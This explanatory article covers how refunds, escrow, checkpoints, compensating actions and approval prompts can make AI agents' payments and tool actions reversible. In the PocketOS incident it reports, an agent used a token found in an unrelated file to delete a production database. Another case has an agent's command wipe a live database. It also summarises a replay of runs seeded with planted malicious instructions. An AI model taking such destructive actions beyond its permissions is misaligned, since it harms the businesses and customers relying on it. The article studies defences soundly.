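If the hotel does neither, the authorisation expires. Shopify, the e-commerce company, says that merchants can also capture a payment in parts, and that they pay fees only on what they capture.

Shopify and the crypto exchange Coinbase built a version for stablecoins in 2025, called the Commerce Payments Protocol. A program on a blockchain holds the money, and a company, the operator, tells it when to capture or void the payment. Once the hold expires, the buyer can reclaim the money without anyone's permission. The operator can refund a captured payment until a second deadline.

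A hold can fail if the money and the item being bought are released at different times. Suppose an airline reserves a seat until noon but the buyer can reclaim the money at 11:30. If the airline issues the ticket at 11:45, the buyer may get both the seat and the money. If the money stays locked until 3 p.m. instead, the buyer may lose the seat at noon and have to wait three hours to pay for another.

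Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, propose a third, earlier deadline, after which nobody may issue the ticket:

last time to issue + M < end of the payment hold ≤ end of the seat reservation − δ

M is the time needed to send a capture and finalize it on the blockchain, and δ is a margin for differences between clocks. With M at five minutes and δ at 30 seconds, the payment hold ends at 11:59:30 and the airline must issue the ticket before 11:54:30.

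The rule still fails if the network is so busy that the capture arrives late. The airline has then issued a ticket, but the buyer can reclaim the money, so the protocol makes the operator pay the airline. The operator can do this only if it has enough reserves. Mohammadkhani and colleagues therefore cap how much the operator can owe on each seller's behalf, and count every offer against the cap as soon as the operator issues it. Otherwise a seller with $90,000 of a $100,000 cap in use could receive a hundred $1,000 orders at once, and each would pass the check even though only ten fit under the cap.

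Holds also tie up the buyer's money and the seller's inventory. An agent with a $1,000 budget that authorises $200 at each of five hotels can't pay for anything else until one of them releases its hold. The proposed protocol reserves the seat before the buyer has committed any money. The reservation is short, but thousands of agents comparing prices could still reserve every seat on a plane without intending to buy any.

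### Payments that stand unless someone objects

With a challenge period, a payment becomes final unless someone objects in time. Most buyers have no complaint, so this avoids paying a judge for every transaction. Mohammadkhani and colleagues vary the length of the period according to the evidence of delivery.

| Purchase | What triggers payment | Time to object |
|---|---|---|
| Asset on the blockchain | The blockchain records the delivery | None |
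| Shipped order, confirmed appointment, flight | A signed receipt from software connected to the seller's system | About 24 hours |
| Work on site, custom order, invoice | The seller's signed statement | About 72 hours |
| Freelance work | The buyer accepts it or an arbiter rules | Until then |

For the two middle groups, the seller gets the money first, and a successful objection leads to a refund. The refund comes from the seller's account, then from money withheld from the seller's earlier sales, and finally from the operator.

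The receipt for a shipped order proves only that the connecting software reported a shipment at a certain time, not that a parcel left the warehouse. The period may also be too short. If it starts at dispatch and the parcel takes three days, it ends two days before the buyer can discover an empty box. The buyer could still ask for an ordinary refund for at least 30 days, but the seller's own system would calculate the amount.

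Some designs treat silence as a refusal. *AESP* (2026) proposes a protocol under which a person reviews any action that breaks the user's spending policy. If the person doesn't answer within a time limit, 30 minutes by default, the agent may not proceed. The user may miss a bargain, but a $5,000 mistake held for review won't go through while they are asleep.

A challenge period also needs some penalty for false objections. If objecting is free, the translation buyer can freeze the seller's $500 for weeks and offer to withdraw the complaint for $100. Designs such as the reversible Ethereum token with a four-day dispute window therefore require the person who complains to put down a deposit, which they can lose.

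### How long a hold should last

A longer hold catches more mistakes but delays every correct payment. A simple model balances the two, with all amounts measured as shares of the payment:

- Each day of delay costs c.
- A payment is wrong with probability p, and a wrong payment loses its whole value.
- People find errors at a constant rate L per day, so 1/L is the average time to find one.
- Stopping a payment during the hold recovers everything, and afterwards nothing is recoverable.
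- Nobody abuses the right to stop a payment.

After T days, a share e^(−LT) of the errors is still undiscovered. The average cost of the hold is

cT + p e^(−LT)

One more day costs c and catches errors worth about pL e^(−LT). The cost is lowest when these are equal, which gives

T = (1/L) ln(pL / c)

If pL is no greater than c, even the first moment of waiting costs more than it saves, so the best hold is none.

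Suppose 1 per cent of payments are wrong and delay costs 0.02 per cent a day, or about 7 per cent a year. The table applies these rates to a $10,000 payment, for which the average loss without a hold is $100.

| Average time to find an error | Best hold | Cost of waiting | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 hours | $0.59 | $0.08 | $0.67 |
| 1 day | 3.9 days | $7.82 | $2.00 | $9.82 |
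| 20 days | 18 days | $36.65 | $40.00 | $76.65 |
| 60 days | None | $0 | $100.00 | $100.00 |

Finding errors within an hour instead of a day saves over $9 per payment, so better checking may be worth more than a longer hold. If a company has stopped checking its agent's purchases, a hold only delays payment, because the company will find almost no errors however long it waits.

Faster checking can also make a hold worthwhile where it wasn't before. If goods lose 5 per cent of their value each day, as fresh fish might, no hold is worthwhile when errors take a day to find. When errors take an hour to find, the best hold is about 1.6 hours.

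The assumption about abuse matters most when prices move. Suppose a buyer can cancel for any reason within a day, and the price typically moves up or down by 2 per cent a day. A buyer who cancels whenever the price falls gains about 0.8 per cent on average, or $80 on a $10,000 purchase. The delay itself costs only $2. A seller would have to charge for this right or, as stock exchanges do, allow cancellation only for proven mistakes.

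The model also assumes that the recipient waits. If the furniture maker orders parts as soon as the buyer's money is in escrow, stopping the payment saves the buyer's money but leaves the maker with the parts.

### Settling shares in one day

Securities markets have been shortening the delay between trade and settlement. US shares took three business days to settle in 2010, two from September 2017 and one from May 2024. Most share trades in the European Union take two days, but the EU, Britain and Switzerland all plan to move to one on 11 October 2027.

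The main benefit of faster settlement is lower credit exposure. A broker that buys $100 million of shares a day has about $300 million of unsettled purchases under a three-day cycle and $100 million under a one-day cycle. If the broker fails after prices have dropped, the clearing house has to cover the drop on a third as many shares under the one-day cycle, so it can ask its members for less collateral.

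A shorter settlement delay leaves less time to correct mistakes, and how much this matters depends on how quickly people find them. If errors take an hour to find on average, almost none remain undetected after one day. If they take a day on average, 37 per cent remain undetected after one day and 5 per cent after three.

For most erroneous share trades, the shorter settlement cycle probably changes little, because members normally have only 30 minutes to complain. It matters more for mistakes that last longer, such as the US Bancorp shares that traded at a tenth of their value for three days. Even then, a longer cycle helps only if somebody has the power to cancel the trades.

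The old three-day settlement cycle gave brokers time to gather cash and shares, and the chance to cancel bad trades was a side effect. In the formula, c includes the risk that the other side fails before settlement. A crisis raises that risk, which favours a shorter delay, but it may also produce more mistaken trades, which favours a longer one.

### Insuring money that escrow can't keep

Escrow works badly when the agent needs the money to do the job. If a user asks an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars, escrow can hold the agent's fee until the exchange is done, but the agent needs the $10 before it can start.

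Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, address this with the Agentic Risk Standard, which treats the fee and the user's money separately. Their example works as follows:

1. The user's assistant and the agent doing the exchange sign an agreement with a $2 fee, and the fee goes into escrow.
2. An underwriter, which works like an insurer, assesses the job. It asks the user for a $0.20 premium and the agent for $1 of collateral.
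3. If both pay, the assistant and either the user or the underwriter approve the release of the $10.
4. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
5. An evaluator compares the result with the agreement. If the agent succeeded, it receives its fee and gets its collateral back.
6. If the agent lost the money in a way the policy covers, the user can claim it back up to the policy's limit. The agent's collateral can cover $1 of the loss, and the underwriter pays the rest.

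If the user declines to pay the premium or the agent refuses to post collateral, the user must sign to accept the whole risk before the job can continue.

The standard compensates the user without reversing the failed exchange. It still needs an evaluator to judge the work and an underwriter that can estimate how often an agent fails. Hua and colleagues consider making that estimate the main obstacle. They also have no agreed way to price harms such as a loss of privacy.

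In a simulation of the design with 5,000 jobs, agents failed 15 per cent of the time on average. When the underwriter charged exactly its expected payout, users bought cover for 45 per cent of jobs, and their average loss fell by 61 per cent. When it charged double that, they bought cover for 13 per cent of jobs, and their average loss fell by 24 per cent. The loss figures leave out the premiums users paid, so the real saving was smaller.

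The simulated underwriter lost 1,412 units of the simulation's currency when it charged only its expected payout. Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter must charge more than its expected payout to survive. That is certainly true of a real underwriter, which has to cover its costs and build reserves, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. By the model's formulas, an underwriter that charges its expected payout breaks even on average, so the loss was probably chance.

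When the underwriter failed to recognise any risk, cover became free, users took it for 82 per cent of jobs, and the underwriter lost 67,483. If insurance for AI agents is popular, that could therefore be a sign that the insurer has priced it too low.

Across premiums, the system also prevented 12 to 23 per cent of failures, mainly because users cancelled jobs when agents refused to post collateral. Some of those jobs would have succeeded, and the results don't count what users lost by cancelling them. Hua and colleagues describe the simulation as deliberately minimal and did not fit it to real data.

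### What agents can use now

x402, a widely used protocol for payments by software, lets an agent pay for something on the web in a single exchange. A server quotes a price, the agent signs a stablecoin payment, and the server sends the data. In the basic "exact" version, the protocol has no built-in way to return the money, as the specification text *Scheme* states.

A newer option, authCapture, adds holds and refunds by building on the Commerce Payments Protocol. A1igator (2026) submitted it to the x402 project in *Add authCapture scheme specification*. The project accepted it into its specification on 13 May 2026, but buyers can use it only if the seller offers it.

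| Design | How a buyer can get money back | Status |
|---|---|---|
| x402 "exact" | Only if the seller sends a separate payment | In use |
| x402 authCapture | Void, reclaim after expiry, or refund | In the specification since May 2026 |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (Stripe and OpenAI) | Refund through an ordinary payment processor | Published |
| AP2 (Google) and Verifiable Intent (Mastercard) | No refund rules, but a record of what the user authorised | Published |
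| ERC-8183 | Evaluator rejects the work, or the deadline passes | Draft |
| Agentic Settlement Protocol | Void, reclaim, refund or challenge | Draft, with no measurements from real use |
| Agentic Risk Standard | Fee refund and insurance claim | Open-source specification, tested in simulation |
| *AESP* | Leaves escrow to another system | Proposed |

The Commerce Payments Protocol is further along than most of these. Its escrow program has passed an audit, according to Mohammadkhani and colleagues. Base, the blockchain that Coinbase started, publishes instructions for using it, though the online demonstration runs on a temporary network with test money.

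Agents also use at least one shared escrow. Xiong and colleagues found agents' payments passing through the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system from the company Virtuals that is separate from Stripe and OpenAI's similarly named protocol. Two of the people behind ERC-8183 come from Virtuals, and EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reported in March 2026 that another blockchain, World Chain, was adopting the draft. World Chain can check that a buyer or evaluator is a real person, which makes it harder to create fake evaluators, though a verified person could still judge dishonestly. One evaluator service was still on a test network and awaiting an outside audit when its developers described it in the forum thread *ERC-8183*.

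Chandler Fang, who co-wrote the Agentic Risk Standard and whose company T54 publishes the code, called the paper a "first step" in Lichtenberg (2026), *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*.

Sellers that keep using final payments can at least publish their refund rules in a form that agents can read. x402station's *x402-signals v0.2.0* (2026) proposes a format for this, covering what a paying agent should do if delivery is late or fails. An agent could then avoid sellers that offer no refunds, but without escrow it would still depend on the seller to return the money.

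## Undo in the tools that agents use

Escrow and refund rights protect payments, but an AI agent that plans a business trip also edits files, makes reservations and sends emails. Software can undo these actions in three main ways. It can hold changes back until someone approves them, restore a saved copy, or take another action that offsets the first.

Suppose a company's agent plans Maya's trip to a conference in Lisbon. It writes the dates into an itinerary that she shares with a colleague, Tom. It books a hotel and a flight, then emails a client there to propose a meeting. But it has misread the date of the conference, so all its arrangements are a week early.

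### Staging changes

With staging, the agent works on a draft. Tom sees the old itinerary until Maya approves the new one, and if she notices the wrong week, the software discards the draft. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that stages the effects of agents' tool calls and discards them if the task fails. In 15 trials with scripted failures, discarding them took a median of about four milliseconds.

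This works for the itinerary because the company controls the file. But the agent can stage the flight booking only by delaying it, and the fare may rise in the meantime. Later steps may also depend on the airline's reply. For example, the agent can't tell the hotel when Maya will arrive until it knows which flight she is on.

### Restoring a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. If the agent saved the itinerary before editing it, Maya can restore the old dates. The software can also return the agent's memory to an earlier point, but neither step cancels her booking with the airline.

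Restoring the agent's memory to a point before the booking can even make things worse. The agent then has no record of Maya's ticket, so it may buy another. It needs a log of its external actions that the restore doesn't erase.

### Compensating actions

In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating action to offset it, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains. If one of the smaller transactions fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the earlier ones in reverse order. Korth's compensating transactions are a more formal treatment of the same idea.

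| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit the itinerary | Put the old dates back | Nothing, if nobody has used the new dates |
| 2. Book the hotel | Cancel free of charge | Nothing |
| 3. Book the flight | Cancel for a $100 fee | A $100 loss |
| 4. Email the client | Send a correction | A client who has read both emails |

The order of the steps affects the cost. Suppose each booking has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the agent books the flight first, there is a 9 per cent chance that the flight booking succeeds and the hotel booking then fails, so cancellation fees average $9 a trip. If it books the hotel first, a failed flight booking costs nothing because the hotel is free to cancel. For the same reason, the email should go last.

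An agent system also needs a way to choose the compensating actions. In SagaLLM, a 2025 system, a language model writes them while it plans the task. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* argues that the model may choose the wrong action or get its details wrong, for example by cancelling somebody else's booking. *POLAR* (2026) instead derives the recovery steps from a formal description of how the tools relate, and shows the steps to the user before the agent acts. It does not simulate the full result of the agent's action, so the steps could still fail.

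### When the confirmation goes missing

Compensation works only if the agent can determine what it has done. Suppose the airline books Maya's flight, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. Maya may end up with two tickets if the agent tries again, or with one she doesn't know about if it gives up.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks, including a subscription renewal and a wire transfer. Each agent did every task twice, once normally and once with the confirmation lost. The agents succeeded in 84 per cent of the normal runs, but on the tasks they had completed normally, they handled the lost confirmation correctly only 47 per cent of the time. Agents that simply retried created duplicates in 53 per cent of runs. The main test used two small language models, but commercial models showed a similar gap.

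The standard protection is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request. If the airline's server receives the same label twice, it makes only one booking. The agents recovered every time in the three tasks where the server recognised these labels. The labels had no effect in six others, because the server had no protection against duplicates. Across all 12 tasks, the improvement was too uneven to rule out chance.

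Changes to the agent alone can't fix this. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an agent's own log of its requests can't replace a record on the receiving server. The agent can check with the airline whether Maya already has a booking only if the airline offers a way to look it up.

*Atomix* (2026) combines retries, compensation and protection against duplicates. In a small test of 30 retail tasks with a fault rate of 30 per cent, agents using the full system completed 57 per cent of the tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished repairs. Agents using a saga or one of five other designs completed between 0 and 7 per cent. Atomix helped most when an action had taken effect but the reply had not arrived.

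Most research on agents doesn't address undo. In their survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27, while 269 covered retrieving stored information. The count of 27 is approximate, because two people who labelled a sample separately agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as including rollback. It also combines three kinds of rollback: restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an outside act such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the last is rarer than the total suggests.

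### Five classes of reversibility

An agent or the person supervising it could take more care over an action if they knew beforehand how hard it would be to undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of reversibility and a program that assigns each tool call to one of them. They classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to tools.

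| Class | What undoing the act takes | Example | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up fares | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved copy | Editing Maya's private notes | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Booking a flight with a $100 cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
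| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help, or open-ended effort | Removing Tom's access to the travel account | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Emailing Maya's passport number to a stranger | Never act without a person's approval | 115 |

An act belongs in R1 only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The program puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4.

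The 115 irreversible tools make up 21 per cent of all the tools, but 57 per cent of those that change anything. Waghmare and Sufi produced these draft labels with help from AI. The percentages are based on the number of tools and don't reflect how often agents use each one.

The human check on the labels was weak. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, but 139 of those ratings were proposals from an AI that Sufi approved in batches. A planned comparison between three people did not take place. Sufi's ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, though Waghmare and Sufi do not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy. Sufi's rating was higher than the draft for 67 tools and lower for six, which suggests that the draft may understate how hard some acts are to undo.

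Even a single email can be hard to classify. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four similar classes and counts a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for an outsider in R4, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Each classification makes sense for some of the emails that the same tool can send. A correction fixes most of the harm if the client has read the wrong date, but none of it if a stranger has read Maya's passport number.

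### What a better model can't fix

Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent's "flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If Maya decides to go to Porto instead, an agent that has only searched for flights can start again and lose only the work it has done. An agent that has booked a flight must pay the cancellation fee, however capable it is. If an agent has done something irreversible that conflicts with her new plan, it can't fully carry that plan out.

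They prove this as a proposition, but the proof follows directly from how they define the classes. The more useful conclusion is that companies can lower these costs by changing the tools, whereas a better language model won't make a ticket refundable. Companies can, for example, add a cancellation function or move irreversible steps to the end of a task.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a measure, ρ, the share of an agent's tools whose effects are either absent or exactly reversible. They infer that, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n of an agent's n actions will cause some unavoidable loss. If ρ is 0.75 and the agent takes 12 actions, at least three would do so on average. This assumes that the agent uses all its tools equally often. An agent might search for flights 50 times and book once, so the estimate could greatly overstate the risk.

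When a user changes her mind, one new method finds the agent's earliest act that conflicts with the new request, compensates for that act and what followed, and keeps everything before it. The method was compared with undoing everything and starting again, in simulated tasks that included planning trips. An AI judge scored the results 3.07 out of 5 for the new method and 3.17 for a full restart, a difference small enough to be chance. The new method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for a restart. But it processed more tokens (pieces of text), about 137,000 per run against 117,000 for a restart, so it didn't save computing. The tools were simulated, so the tests didn't involve getting a real airline to accept a cancellation.

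### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

Suppose the agent enters the wrong dates in the shared itinerary, and Tom then adds the client's address. Maya notices the error and restores the copy from before the agent's edit. This corrects the dates but also removes the address Tom added.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to restore a text file, each on four versions of the file.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it | Merge the versions |
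|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | Works |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

All four versions gave the same results. A test that compared the file only with its original state would count the erasures as successes, because the restored file matches the original exactly.

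Other tools had the same problem. Programmers use Git to keep successive versions of their files, and a common command moves back one version. When a colleague had saved a version after the agent's, that command undid the colleague's changes and kept the agent's. In a small database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it.

After an agent closed a browser tab, Chromium and Firefox could recover unsaved text from a simple form, but Safari could not. None of the three recovered text from a richer editor.

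Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general. The colleague's edits all came before the restore began. Separate test software did the merging and restoring, because Waghmare and Sufi's program classifies acts but can't undo them.

### PocketOS and its deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. The company lost its main database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

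A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that a login didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a password-like token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The volume held the real database, and the call deleted it in nine seconds.

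If the volume had been deleted through Railway's website, the customer would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used a programming interface that deleted it at once. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion was probably R1 through the website and at best R3 through the interface, where only Railway's staff could recover the data.

There were several copies, and they helped in different ways:

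- **Railway's ordinary backups.** Crane wrote that they were on the same volume and disappeared with it. Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that the deletion made them look unavailable. Either way, PocketOS couldn't use them when it needed them.
- **A three-month-old backup.** It got the service running again, but without any bookings or new customers since then.
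- **Other companies' records.** Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.
- **Railway's disaster backups.** Railway keeps these at another site in case of events such as a fire or a hardware failure. It used them to recover the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether this would work.

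The last backup saved the data, but it did not help on Saturday morning, when drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. After PocketOS restored the old backup, its payment company, Stripe, was still billing customers who were missing from the database. Any bookings that firms entered before the full recovery would have been missing from the recovered version, so somebody would have had to merge the two databases.

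Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to its API and also delayed the deletion of backups. These delays protect against only some mistakes. When another customer accidentally deleted data from inside a database and asked for a similar rescue, someone replied in the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the two cases were "very different". In the first case, Railway's snapshot had covered the deletion of a whole volume.

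### How often to ask a person

Crane wants services to require confirmation before any destructive action, in a form that an agent can't complete by itself. The drawback is that people have to answer the confirmation requests.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to estimate how often the agent would have stopped to ask for approval under different policies. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a particular act.

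| Policy | Questions in 1,209 harmless runs | Attacks it would have stopped to ask about, out of 29 | Successful harmless runs with no questions, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity acts | 1,087 | 9 | 312 |
| Ask before acts that change data | 1,895 | 18 | 118 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 29 | 119 |

The session guard's checks depend on both the five classes and what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard asks for approval before each act that could send data to an unapproved destination. For example, if Maya's agent has opened her passport file, the guard must ask before the agent emails a hotel.

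The guard produced nine more questions than the simple rule about changing data, but it also covered 11 more attacks. It covered those 11 only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data out. If those visits count as ordinary reading, the guard covers 18 attacks, the same number as the simple rule. We also can't tell from the replay whether a person would have refused any of the harmful acts.

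People have to answer about 1.6 questions from the guard per harmless task. At 30 seconds each, that would take 13 hours a day at a company whose agents do 1,000 tasks a day. Limiting the questions to those before high-severity acts would cut this to about seven and a half hours, but the guard would miss 20 of the 29 attacks.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the loss that would remain after any undo. Let p be the chance that an act is a mistake, r the chance that the person notices, L the remaining loss and c the cost of the interruption. Asking pays if

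p × r × L > c

Suppose one act in 1,000 is a mistake, people notice half of the mistakes, and 30 seconds of their time costs $0.33. Asking is then worthwhile only if L exceeds $660. Maya's $100 cancellation fee is well below that, so the agent should book the flight without asking, perhaps within a monthly limit on such fees. The loss from deleting a company's only copy of its bookings is far above it. Frequent questions about small risks can make people miss more of the serious mistakes. If they notice only one mistake in ten, the threshold rises to about $3,300.

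A person can also approve a destructive command because it looks reasonable. In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was watching Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, clean up duplicate cloud resources. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he writes that the agent proposed removing them all with one command, which seemed logical, so he didn't stop it. He hadn't noticed that the agent had loaded an older list of resources, which included the live database of his course platform. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the backups he could see. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data, as Fortune (2026) also reported. He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself.

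A question that listed the live database among the things to be deleted might have stopped him. Showing the recovery steps, as *POLAR* does, could help in the same way, because the person would see from an empty list that the action can't be undone.

Making acts reversible can remove the need to ask about them, but in the replay, saving a copy before each suitable file edit removed only one of the guard's 1,904 questions in harmless runs. This was because very few of the recorded acts were edits to private files. Reversibility could make more difference for acts like the deletion at PocketOS. A 48-hour delay on deletions requires no question, and Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, well within that period.
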